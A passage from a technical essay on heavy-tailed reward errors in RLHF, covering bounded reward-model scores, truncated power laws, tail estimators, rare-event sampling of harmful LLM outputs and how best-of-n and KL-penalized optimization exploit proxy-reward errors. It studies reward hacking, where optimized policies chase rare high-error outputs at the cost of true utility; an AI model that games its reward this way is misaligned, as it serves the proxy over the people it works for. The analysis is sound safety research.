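With p = 1/4, the full chain's reward per nat is about 74 for ten repetitions and 38,000 for twenty. These are close to the previous section's figures for power laws capped at a thousand and a million, but here the length limit sets the cap. A slightly longer limit can therefore change the optimal policy greatly. At β = 1,000, the optimal policy gives the full chain about 5% of its probability when 14 repetitions fit and more than 99.99% when 15 fit.

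The choice of reward scale matters as much as the pattern. Kwa and colleagues note that reparameterizing a heavy-tailed reward can sometimes make it light-tailed, and taking the logarithm does so here. Each repetition then adds ln 2 to the reward and ln 4 to the surprisal, so the chain gains 0.5 units of reward per nat of surprisal at any length. Taking the logarithm doesn't help if the original scale matters, as it does for the stock-trading agent's profits.

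### Scores from a linear layer

Most RLHF rewards come instead from a model that scores the whole text with a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which a small linear layer is applied to the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes at the last token.

In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe one of the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. To build it, they replaced the last layer of Llama2-7B-Chat with a linear layer that has one output. In their code, which matches this description, the layer has no added constant, and the score is its value at the last token before any padding.

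Llama models use RMS normalization, which rescales a state by its root mean square. The documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, gives the formula. For a state z with d entries and learned weights g, entry i becomes

h_i = g_i · z_i / √(mean(z²) + c),

where c is a tiny positive constant that prevents division by zero. Before multiplication by g, the squares of the rescaled entries add up to at most d. If the linear layer has weights w and reads a state normalized in this way, its score is Σ w_i · h_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a sum of products is at most the product of the two lists' lengths, then gives

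|score| ≤ √d · √( Σ (w_i · g_i)² ).

The bound on the score does not depend on the length limit T. For example, with d = 4,096 and a second factor of 1, every score lies between −64 and 64, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. The bound comes from the normalization before the linear layer, although Mroueh was right that a linear layer has no built-in limit. Anyone with the trained weights can compute the bound.

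Du and colleagues prove that, even without a final normalization, a transformer's final states stay within one bounded region at every sequence length, provided that its input vectors do. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors, and the norm of an average cannot exceed the largest norm among the vectors averaged, however many there are. The remaining operations are continuous and act on each position separately, so they map a bounded region to another bounded region. A linear layer applied to the final states therefore also has a bounded output.

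This conflicts with Kwa and colleagues, who call the rewards in an early RLHF implementation unbounded, and with the RLHF Book, which says that reward models commonly use unbounded scores. The book's statement refers to the training formula, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. The formula accepts any real numbers, but a trained transformer can produce only a limited range of them. Fitting human choices doesn't require a wide range either, since a score difference of 10 already corresponds to a preference probability of 99.995%.

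Increasing T can bring the highest attainable score closer to the bound, but it doesn't raise the bound. In the example with scores between −64 and 64, a set of outputs with a surprisal of 20 nats can gain at most 128/20 = 6.4 units of reward per nat at any length. This limit doesn't make the reward model safe, because at β = 0.1 an extra reward of about 2 is enough for such a set to dominate the optimized policy's outputs, and the bound allows 64 times that.

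The code for the Starling model sets an even stricter limit by keeping only the last 2,048 tokens of its input. Once an answer fills that window, each additional token pushes out an earlier one. This multiplies the number of possible sequences by 32,000 but adds no new possible scores.

A small output space can still have rewards that closely follow a power law. In the doubling pattern, if the only choice is whether to continue or stop, a limit of twenty repetitions allows just 21 outputs, but their rewards span six powers of ten. The range of the reward therefore matters far more than the number of sequences. Even with more than 10^2000 possible texts, there is no reason to expect heavy-tailed behavior if the reward model can only assign scores between −64 and 64 and β is large enough.

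### No length limit

Outputs without a length limit form a countably infinite set, and their rewards can be strictly heavy-tailed. Whether they are depends on the same relationship between reward and length.

Without a length limit, the b/ε ceiling on a transformer's tail ratio still applies, so a reward that adds at most b per token is light-tailed. A reward can be heavy-tailed only if it grows faster than linearly with length on at least some outputs. The doubling pattern grows this fast and has a power-law tail with a finite mean of 1.5, so Theorems 1 and 3 apply to it as stated. A linear layer on a transformer's final state still gives bounded scores, so they remain light-tailed.

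Other architectures can behave differently. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network, a type that carries a running state from token to token. Its probability of stopping at step t is 1/(t + 1), so it stops eventually with probability 1 but lasts at least n tokens with probability 1/(n + 1). A reward of one point per token is therefore heavy-tailed. The reward per nat of lasting n tokens is n / ln(n + 1), which is 145 for a thousand tokens and 72,000 for a million. The base policy's average reward is infinite before anyone optimizes it.

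### Replacing a large finite set with a continuum

Theorists often treat a huge finite output space as if it were continuous. Balasundaram and Rameshwar precisely measure the resulting error in one case. They compare exponential tilting with best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) showed in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the two methods become equivalent for long outputs when tokens are independent and rewards add up across tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's first comparison extends this result to tokens that depend on earlier ones. For outputs of length T and n = exp(δT), the KL divergence between the two resulting policies, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows.

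Because the theorem divides the divergence by T, it describes typical behavior per token. The total divergence may still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than T. With δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the theorem would also require e^100, or about 10^43, samples. It covers only additive rewards, which are sums of bounded local terms and do not develop a heavy tail.

The second comparison fixes the length and varies the number of outputs. Let y be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the reward be

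r(y) = b + β(n − 1) · ln y.

Tilting multiplies the density at y by exp(r/β), which is proportional to y^(n−1). Best-of-n gives the density n · y^(n−1), because the largest of n uniform draws is at most y with probability y^n, so the two policies are identical. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, among continuous rewards, the policies match only when the reward has this distribution, that of a maximum b minus an exponentially distributed amount.

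They then replace the continuum with d equally likely outputs at y = 1/d, 2/d, ..., 1 and keep the same reward formula. Best-of-n now selects output i with probability (i^n − (i − 1)^n) / d^n, while tilting selects it with probability proportional to i^(n−1). For n of at least 4, the KL divergence between them is

n / (8(n − 2)) · 1/d², plus terms of order 1/d³.

With n = 4 and ten outputs, best-of-n chooses the top output 34.4% of the time and tilting chooses it 33.1% of the time. The exact divergence between them is 0.0018 nats, compared with 0.0025 from the leading term. With a thousand outputs, the divergence is about 0.00000025 nats. So for this reward, results derived for a continuum hold almost exactly for a large finite set, and we shouldn't reject the continuum argument just because the set is finite.

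The result does not extend to extremely high rewards, because this reward has a maximum of b in both the finite and the continuous version. With n = 4, about half of all outputs score within 2.1β of that maximum. The finite version leaves out the far end of the lower tail, which both methods almost never select.

A heavy-tailed reward on the same d equally likely outputs behaves very differently. If output i has reward √(d/i), the rewards follow the power law x^(−2) up to a maximum of √d. Tilting with β = 10 then gives the top output 2% of the probability when d is 1,000, about 60% when d is 10,000 and more than 99.9% when d is 100,000. The top output's share grows because adding outputs raises the maximum reward. As d grows, the tilted policies don't approach a continuous optimal policy, because none exists for the power law without a maximum.

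## How many samples does it take to notice the maximum?

Developers cannot score every output to find a reward's maximum, so they draw outputs from the base policy and study the distribution of their scores. If the reward follows a power law up to a maximum, a small sample will probably contain nothing near that maximum and will look like a sample from the unbounded law. Values at the maximum start to appear at a sample size of roughly one divided by the base policy's probability of reaching it, and a much larger sample will contain many of them.

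### Soft and hard truncation

Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World*, made this precise for sums of observations. They considered quantities that fit a power law but have an upper limit, such as file sizes on a disk format with a 4 GB maximum, or an insurer's losses under a reinsurance contract. In their model, H is a draw from a power law with index α, so P(H > x) falls roughly like x^(−α). Any draw up to the cap M counts in full, and a larger one counts as M, possibly plus a light-tailed random amount. The cap may rise with the number of draws n.

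The expected number of draws beyond the cap is n · P(H > M). The truncation is soft if this number goes to zero as n grows, and hard if it goes to infinity.

Under soft truncation, the capped sum has the same limiting distribution as the uncapped one. If we compute both sums from the same n draws, they can differ only if at least one draw exceeds M. The probability of that is at most n · P(H > M), which goes to zero. For 0 < α < 2, the limit is a non-normal stable law, which also has a power-law tail. Even in a very long sum, the largest single draw accounts for a noticeable share of the fluctuation.

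Under hard truncation at a cap M, the sum's deviation from its mean, divided by √(n · M² · P(H > M)), approaches a normal distribution with variance 2/(2 − α). The divisor is M times the square root of the expected number of draws that would exceed M without truncation, so it eventually becomes much larger than any single draw.

The comparison requires 0 < α < 2 because above 2 the power law has a finite variance, and its sums become normal with or without a cap. Chakrabarty (2011), in *Effect of Truncation on Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Random Vectors*, studied exceptionally large sums instead and found the same dividing line for every α > 0, with some extra conditions on the cap when α is 2 or more. Under soft truncation, when a sum is far above its typical size but well below M, the cause is usually one huge draw. A sum above 1.5M requires two such draws, and its probability is proportional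 to the square of n · P(H > M).

For example, if α = 1.5 and all the probability above a cap of 10,000 is placed at the cap, the base probability of the top value is 10,000^(−1.5), or one in a million.

| Draws | Expected draws at the cap | Median largest value without the cap | Median largest value with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 590 | 590 |
| 10^6 | 1 | 12,800 | 10,000 |
| 10^9 | 1,000 | 1.3 million | 10,000 |

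The same reward can look heavy-tailed in a sample of 10,000 outputs but have approximately normally distributed averages in samples of a billion, where a thousand scores equal the maximum. Soft and hard truncation are strictly properties of a sequence of caps, and a trained reward model has only one cap. With a fixed cap, as Chakrabarty points out, any effect of the heavy tail eventually disappears as the sample grows. For a real reward, then, the useful question is whether the sample size n is well below or well above 1/P(H > M).

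The theorems above concern averages over draws from the base policy. They don't affect which policies exist, and an optimized policy can raise the probability of the top value regardless of how many draws anyone has made. In the example, the top value's surprisal is 13.8 nats and its reward per nat is about 720. At β = 100, the optimal policy gives the top value more than 98% of the probability, even though averages over a billion base-policy samples look normal.

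### Measuring the tail with the Hill estimator

The usual tool for reading a power law's index off a sample is the Hill estimator. It uses only the largest values:

1. Sort the sample and pick a number k.
2. Take the (k + 1)-th largest value as a threshold.
3. Divide each of the k values above it by the threshold and take the natural logarithm.
4. Average the k logarithms.

If the threshold is 10 and the values above it are 15, 20, 40 and 80, the natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.14, which corresponds to an index of 1/1.14, or 0.88. A higher average means a heavier tail.

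*Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) explains why this works. The logarithm of a power-law variable is exponentially distributed, and an exponential variable's average excess over any threshold is the same, here 1/α. The average excess of the logarithms therefore estimates 1/α wherever we put the threshold, as long as the power law holds above it.

This no longer holds with a cap, because the largest values are smaller than the power law predicts. In the example with a cap of 10,000, the average reading is close to (1 − n · P(H > M)/k)/α once k exceeds the number of draws at the cap. With a billion draws, the answer depends heavily on k.

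| k | Threshold | Hill reading | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | infinite |
| 2,000 | 6,300 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 2,150 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky prove that the estimator still converges to 1/α if k is much larger than the expected number of exceedances and much smaller than n. Since nobody observes the cap, they propose choosing k from the data. They take the fraction of the sample that exceeds some share of the largest observation, raise it to a power between 0 and 1, and multiply by n. With both the share and the power set to one half, a billion draws from the example give a k of about 1.7 million, well within the range where the estimate is right. If many values are near the cap, the fraction includes them, and the power makes k far larger than their number. The rule also works under soft truncation, so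 the user doesn't have to know the regime beforehand.

Another remedy is to correct the reading. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, treat the case in which values above the cap never occur, instead of piling up at it. With R equal to the threshold divided by the largest observation, they solve

Hill reading = 1/α + R^α · ln R / (1 − R^α)

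for α. Since ln R is negative, the last term represents the shortfall that the cap causes. They applied this to the 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 1,000 people. On the 21 deadliest, the uncorrected index is 0.90 and the corrected one is 0.43. Ignoring the cap thus makes the tail below it look much lighter than it is. Their fitted maximum is around 400,000 deaths. In data on wildfires, a cap fits the sizes of those in Alberta far better than an unbounded law, while for Portugal they could not reject the unbounded law.

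### Testing whether the cap shows

To decide between soft and hard truncation, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky raise every observation to a power A larger than α, add up the results and divide by the largest of them. This ratio stays small under soft truncation, because a few observations dominate the sum, but grows without bound under hard truncation, because many observations are nearly as large as the largest. With α = 1.5 and A = 2.5, the ratio averages about 2.5 without a cap, and the test rejects soft truncation at the 5% level when the ratio is above 5.8. A billion draws from the example would give a ratio of about 2,500.

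A separate test takes hard truncation as the default hypothesis. The paper applies both tests to two records of an hour's internet traffic at a large company, each with more than 20 million observations. One record contained delays between successive exchanges, split into four stretches. The tests rejected soft truncation at the 5% level for three of the four but did not reject hard truncation for any, so the fourth stretch was compatible with both. The other record contained the sizes of transferred objects, and the tests rejected neither hypothesis for it. The paper concludes that the field needs more powerful tests.

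Better tests would help only up to a point. The argument for the soft case implies that 10,000 draws from the example are identical with and without the cap in at least 99% of runs, so no test can detect the cap with a probability more than one percentage point above its false-alarm rate.

### Light tails that read as heavy

A further weakness of the Hill estimator, which matters more for reward models, is that it gives a positive estimate whatever the distribution. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* illustrates this with a log-normal sample. The correct estimate there is zero because a log-normal's tail, though heavy, shrinks faster than any power law. Light-tailed samples also give positive estimates.

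Suppose we draw 30,000 values from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and use the top 100. The threshold is about ln 300, or 5.7, and the values above it exceed it by 1 on average. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold average about 0.15, as they would for a power law with an index between 6 and 7. This is not far from the 0.20 that Kwa and colleagues obtained from one reward model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. The exponential average falls very slowly as the sample grows, and is still 0.07 for the top 100 of 30 million draws.

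*Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) criticizes evidence for power laws in markets on the same grounds. It reports that a distribution with exponential tails produced Hill estimates typical of very heavy tails, and concludes that such estimates prove nothing by themselves.

Plotting the reading against k gives some protection against mistaking an exponential tail for a power law. For a pure power law, the plot is flat apart from noise. For the 30,000 exponential draws, the reading rises from 0.15 at k = 100 to 0.24 at k = 1,000. *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (2017) shows such a plot for 500 exponential draws, which also generally rises with k. But noise can make the plot drift for a genuine power law too. In the simulations of *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012), samples of a thousand gave no statistically significant estimate of the index, and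 the paper recommends at least a million observations.

Rewards have an arbitrary zero point, unlike file sizes and earthquake deaths. Adding 10 to every reward changes neither the optimal policy nor the reward per nat, since both depend only on differences, but it does change the ratios in the Hill estimator. For the 30,000 exponential draws, it lowers the Hill reading from 0.15 to 0.06 and raises the implied index from about 6.6 to about 17. If some of the top values are negative, the logarithms may be undefined. A Hill reading on a reward model means little without the offset, the value of k and a comparison with light-tailed samples of the same size.

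### How far down a sample reaches

An estimator can't measure an event that is missing from its sample. An event with base probability p occurs N · p times on average in N independent draws, so we can expect to see it at least once only if its surprisal, −ln p, is at most ln N.

| Draws | ln N (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 |
| 1 million | 13.8 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 |

Each additional nat of surprisal means an event takes about 2.7 times as many draws to observe. If an event doesn't occur in N draws, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N, which puts its surprisal above about ln N − 1.1. At that confidence level, a sample of a million outputs with no exploits rules out exploits with a surprisal below about 12.7 nats. The one-in-a-billion glitch described earlier would be missing from 99.9% of samples that size.

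Optimization can favor outputs that are too rare to find by sampling. At β = 0.1, the extra reward from a set of outputs with a surprisal of 30 nats outweighs the KL penalty if it exceeds 3. Seeing one example by direct sampling would take about 10 trillion draws. Developers face a milder version of this problem whenever they release a model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that events almost impossible to observe in testing still happen at the scale of public use.

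Importance sampling can estimate smaller probabilities than direct sampling with the same number of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely tokens, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. To estimate the probability of a harmful response with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations so that harmful answers became common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original probability. With 500 samples they could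 estimate probabilities around 10^(−4), or 9.2 nats in negative log probability. Direct sampling with 500 draws reaches 6.2 nats, so the gain is about 3 nats.

Another approach estimates tail probabilities in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sample prompts, keep those whose responses score highest on some measure of severity, generate variations that score at least as high, and repeat. The probability of the final event is the product of the stages' probabilities. If each stage keeps the top tenth, five stages reach a probability of one in 100,000, but each stage only has to estimate a probability of one in ten. The researchers applied the method to overlong and repetitive responses in twelve models, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They warn against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in actual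 use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

Importance sampling works well only if the altered model produces the same rare outputs as the original would, and the staged method needs moderately extreme cases that lead to the more extreme ones. Both methods could miss an error in a reward model that has nothing unusual around it.

### Can a fitted tail be extended?

The remaining option is to fit a curve to the top of the sample and extend it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a quantity with a known maximum, the probability p that a model's response to a given query shows some unwanted behavior, such as giving dangerous information. The goal is to predict the highest p among the many queries a deployed model will receive, using only a small evaluation set.

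Since p cannot exceed 1, a straight line through the largest values of p would eventually cross the limit. They therefore transform it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which has no maximum. A probability of 10^(−10) becomes −3.1, one half becomes 0.37, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. They then assume that the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is a linear function of ψ in the upper tail. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

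On the original scale, this means −ln p for the worst query in n falls as a power of n. Suppose −ln p is 20 for the worst query in a hundred and 10 for the worst in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in n then halves −ln p, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is 2.5. That is a probability of 8%, compared with 0.005% for the worst query in the thousand. The forecast for p stays below 1 however far the line is extended.

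The straight line is based on extreme value theory, in which the largest values of many distributions approach one of three standard forms. The line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution, which is one of the three. Jones and colleagues support this choice with an analogy to scaling laws in language model training, but the analogy doesn't prove that the choice is correct.

Their main test covered 19 questions about dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a particular answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for two versions of Claude and the corresponding base models. The longest extrapolation was a factor of 900. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which amounts to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p.

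| | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluation sets helped, and the errors were much smaller in a test on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power (0.06, against 0.12 for the baseline). The method clearly extracts information from the tail that the baseline misses, but it can also make large errors. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten data points makes it sensitive to chance and that the evaluation set may not reach the true tail. They also assumed that evaluation and deployment queries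 come from the same distribution.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to the top 50 of 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of only 2,050 prompts.

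Schwarzer and Niekum break the error into parts. Random variation in the top scores tends to push the forecast too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. The forecast is also too high if the scores have a lighter tail than the line assumes, and too low if the tail is heavier. The most serious error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. The line then describes only the common prompts, and fitting it more carefully cannot correct that. Their solution is to fine-tune the model until its tail is easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

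Extending the tail of a reward is harder than this in one respect. The transformation relies on the known maximum of a probability, which is 1, but the highest reward that any output attains is usually unknown. A bound computed from the reward model's weights may be far above it. Beirlant and colleagues warn against using their corrected estimator to extrapolate far beyond the data when the maximum is too high to detect from the sample, which is when a developer would want to extrapolate.

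Suppose two rewards follow the power law with index 1.5, but one is capped at 10,000 and the other at a billion. In at least 99% of runs, 10,000 draws would be the same for both rewards, and so would any curve fitted to those draws. But the peak reward per nat is about 720 for the first reward and 32 million for the second. At β = 10,000, the top value of the first reward stays rare under the optimal policy, while the top value of the second gets nearly all the probability.

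## Does stronger selection destroy true value for good, or only over a range?

If the error has a maximum and is independent of true utility, any fall in true utility under stronger selection is temporary. True utility falls when outputs with large errors start to be selected. It rises again once the samples include several outputs with the largest error, because the one with the highest true utility is then selected from among them. If the largest error is rare, this recovery can require more samples than anyone could draw. If the error depends on true utility, true utility may never recover.

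### Keeping only outputs above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues replace the KL penalty in their last two theorems with a simpler form of optimization, which keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward U = V + X exceeds a threshold t, and then raises t. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Theorem 5 gives two conditions under which, with heavy-tailed errors, the average V of the remaining outputs returns to its base value as t grows. First, the error X must be subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) goes to 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it alone. Power laws and the e^(−√x) tail both qualify. Second, the tail of V must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for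 some p > 1.

Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed errors, such as normal errors, for which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero. With such errors, if V has no upper limit, the average V of the remaining outputs grows without limit, whatever the tail of V looks like.

Both results come from the same calculation. An output with true utility v passes the threshold t with probability P(X > t − v), where X is the error, so selection reweights the base distribution of V by that factor. If P(X > x) follows the power law x^(−3) and the threshold is 1,000, raising v from 0 to 1 multiplies an output's chance of passing by only 1.003, and this advantage vanishes as t grows. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the same increase in v multiplies the chance by about 15,000.

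Neither theorem covers the exponential tail e^(−x), which lies between them. With this tail, one more unit of V multiplies the chance of passing any high threshold by e, so the average of a standard normal V settles at 1 as the threshold rises. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for best-of-n when true utility is bounded. As n grows, true utility approaches its maximum under normal error, levels off above its base value under exponential-type error, and returns to its base value under heavy-tailed error.

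A cap on the error reverses the conclusion of Theorem 5. If X never exceeds b, every output with U > t has V > t − b, so the average V must grow without limit as t does. The conclusion of Theorem 6 still holds, although its condition becomes 0/0 above the cap. However, the cap has no effect until the threshold gets close to it. Suppose the x^(−3) error is capped at a million, with any larger value replaced by a million. At a threshold of 1,000, the cap doesn't change the chance of passing for any output with V above −999,000. Only about one output in 10^18 scores near a million, so Theorem 5 describes what happens at every threshold that sampling could reach.

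Whether the error is independent of V matters more than the cap. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. An output with V outside that range passes a threshold of 10 only if V itself exceeds 10, which has a probability below 10^(−23), so nearly all the outputs that pass have V between −1 and 1 and a large error. As the threshold t rises, the average V of the outputs that pass tends to 1, because an output with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error than others in the range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the average stays bounded either way. If every output had the same normal error with variance 4, the average V would be about t/5 and would keep growing.

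### What best-of-n does to the base policy

Developers rarely set a threshold, but best-of-n has a similar effect because the winner of n draws usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of the base distribution. When every output is rare, best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by n · u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of base-policy draws that score no higher than that output, as in the earlier example with uniform draws. This factor is at most n, so an output with a surprisal of s nats stays rare until n is around e^s.

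The average logarithm of the factor under the new policy is its KL divergence from the base policy:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for a finite set of outputs it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows forever. In general, the true divergence levels off once n far exceeds one divided by the base probability of the top output. The formula is nearly exact for long texts. If no output has a base probability above 10^(−12), it is off by at most 0.000002 nats at n = 1,000.

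Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so an error of 20 and an error of 20 million have the same effect if both put an output at the top. But the KL-penalized optimum also depends on the size of the error.

This also limits how much proxy reward best-of-n can gain. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reward's tail is at most 2 · exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some K, the gain grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). For standard normal rewards, the highest of n draws averages at most √(2 ln n), a classical bound restated in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). At n = 1,000, the bound is 3.7 and the average is 3.2. For the heavy tail e^(−√x), where θ = ½, the highest of 1,000 draws averages about 58. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for rewards of this kind. Their bound rules out an unlimited proxy score at a fixed n, but it doesn't cover true utility,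 which can still fall back to its base value.

### A rare error of one size

Suppose V is standard normal and the error is 20 with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, independently of V. Any output with the error outscores every output without it, since V is practically never anywhere near 20. The table shows the average true utility of the best-of-n output.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected draws with the error | Average true utility |
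|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 5.9 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 10^5 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 10^6 | 12.8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10^7 | 15.1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10^9 | 19.7 | 1,000 | 3.2 |

At n = 1,000, the error almost never appears, so best-of-n picks the output with the highest V. At n = 100,000, the highest V averages 4.4, but in about 10% of runs best-of-n picks an output with the error instead, which lowers the average V of the picked outputs to 4.0.

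With a million draws, no draw has the error in 37% of runs, and the winner's V averages 4.9. In another 37%, exactly one draw has the error and wins whatever its V, so the winner's V averages zero. In the remaining 26%, two or more draws have the error and the best of them wins; its V usually averages between 0.5 and 1. Over all runs, the winner's V averages 2.0.

With ten million draws, about ten have the error. They all gain the same 20 points from it, so best-of-n picks the one with the highest V, which averages 1.5. From here on, best-of-n selects for V again, but only about one draw in a million is useful. A billion draws reach the same V as a thousand did at the start. Without the error, they would have reached 6.1.

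Between the values in the table, true utility peaks at about 4.0 near n = 50,000 and falls to a low of about 1.0 near n = 3 million. It then rises, but doesn't pass its earlier peak until n is around 20 billion.

By contrast, the KL-penalized optimum for the same reward has an average V of 1/β, because V and X are independent, so its average V rises as β decreases. But much of its KL divergence comes from making the error more likely. At 5.9 nats, 46% of its outputs have the error and its average V is only 0.7, compared with 3.2 for best-of-1,000.

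### Errors of many sizes

The recovery in this example depends on many draws having exactly the same error. If some outputs have larger errors, one of them can win before selection finds a good output among those with the smaller error.

Suppose the error can be 20, 40, 80 or 160, with probabilities of 10^(−6), 10^(−7), 10^(−8) and 10^(−9). Each doubling in size makes an error ten times rarer, as in a power law with an index of about 3.3.

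| n | One error size | Four error sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 10^6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10^7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10^8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 10^9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10^10 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 10^12 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

If errors come in only one size, ten million draws include about ten that tie on the error. With four sizes, they also include about one draw with an error of 40, which is usually selected even though its V is ordinary. The same thing happens at each larger error size, so true utility stays low until n passes a billion and several draws have the largest error, 160. True utility is therefore low from the point where errors first outweigh V until the sample contains several draws with the maximum error.

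Adding larger, rarer errors lengthens this stretch. If the maximum error has a surprisal of 60 nats, the recovery starts around n = e^60, or 10^26.

How far true utility falls depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. When each error size is ten times rarer than the one before, roughly ten draws can share the top error before a larger one appears, and true utility stays between about 0.6 and 0.7. When each size is only twice as rare, few draws share the top error, and true utility stays near 0.2. For a smooth power law, the gap between the largest error and the next largest keeps growing with n, so V has less influence on which output wins. True utility returns to its base value of zero, as in Theorem 5, until n is large enough for several draws to reach the cap.

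Kwa and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with n up to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. They drew V from a normal or a mildly heavy-tailed distribution and tried several distributions for the error. With normal errors, V rose throughout. In five of six combinations with log-normal or Student-t errors, V rose at first and began to fall between n = 100 and n = 1,000. In the sixth, V peaked at about the largest n they tested. With an extremely heavy-tailed Lévy error, V never rose significantly above zero.

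Capping the errors would hardly have changed these curves. For best-of-n, a cap matters only when at least two draws exceed it, because a single draw above the cap wins either way. In the setting with the heavier Student-t error, which has a standard deviation of 1, a cap at 100 would matter in about one trial in 10,000 even at the largest n.

### Where the recovery stops

In a finite output space, V also has a maximum, so the recovery can't continue forever. As n grows, best-of-n converges to the top-scoring outputs, as the KL-penalized optimum does when β goes to zero, and true utility converges to the V of those outputs.

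How high that is depends on which outputs exist. Suppose that in the one-error example only 1,000 different outputs have the error, all equally likely, with a combined base probability of one in a million. If their true utilities look like 1,000 random draws from the standard normal, the best of them has a V of about 3.2. Once n is well above a billion, best-of-n nearly always returns that output, so V stops recovering at about 3.2, below the peak of 4.0 that best-of-n reached with 50,000 draws.

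Exact independence between the error and V would prevent this, as it does for the KL-penalized optimum, but a language model's output space may not contain an output with both the largest error and the largest V. For example, if repeating a phrase earns the highest score but spoils the text, even the best output that repeats a phrase may be poor.

### How many times can true utility turn?

Developers may stop drawing samples at the first peak in true utility and assume it is the only one, so it matters whether true utility can fall and then rise again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) defines a hacking threshold, beyond which more optimization lowers true reward while proxy reward and KL divergence keep growing. Its Theorem 1 states that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning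 point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The one-error example is a counterexample, because capping V at −10 and 10 makes it bounded without changing any figure in the table, and true utility still rises, falls and rises again. The proof goes wrong by applying a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The paper's procedure chooses n at a point where the average true reward stops changing, which in the example could be the peak near 50,000 or the low point near three million.

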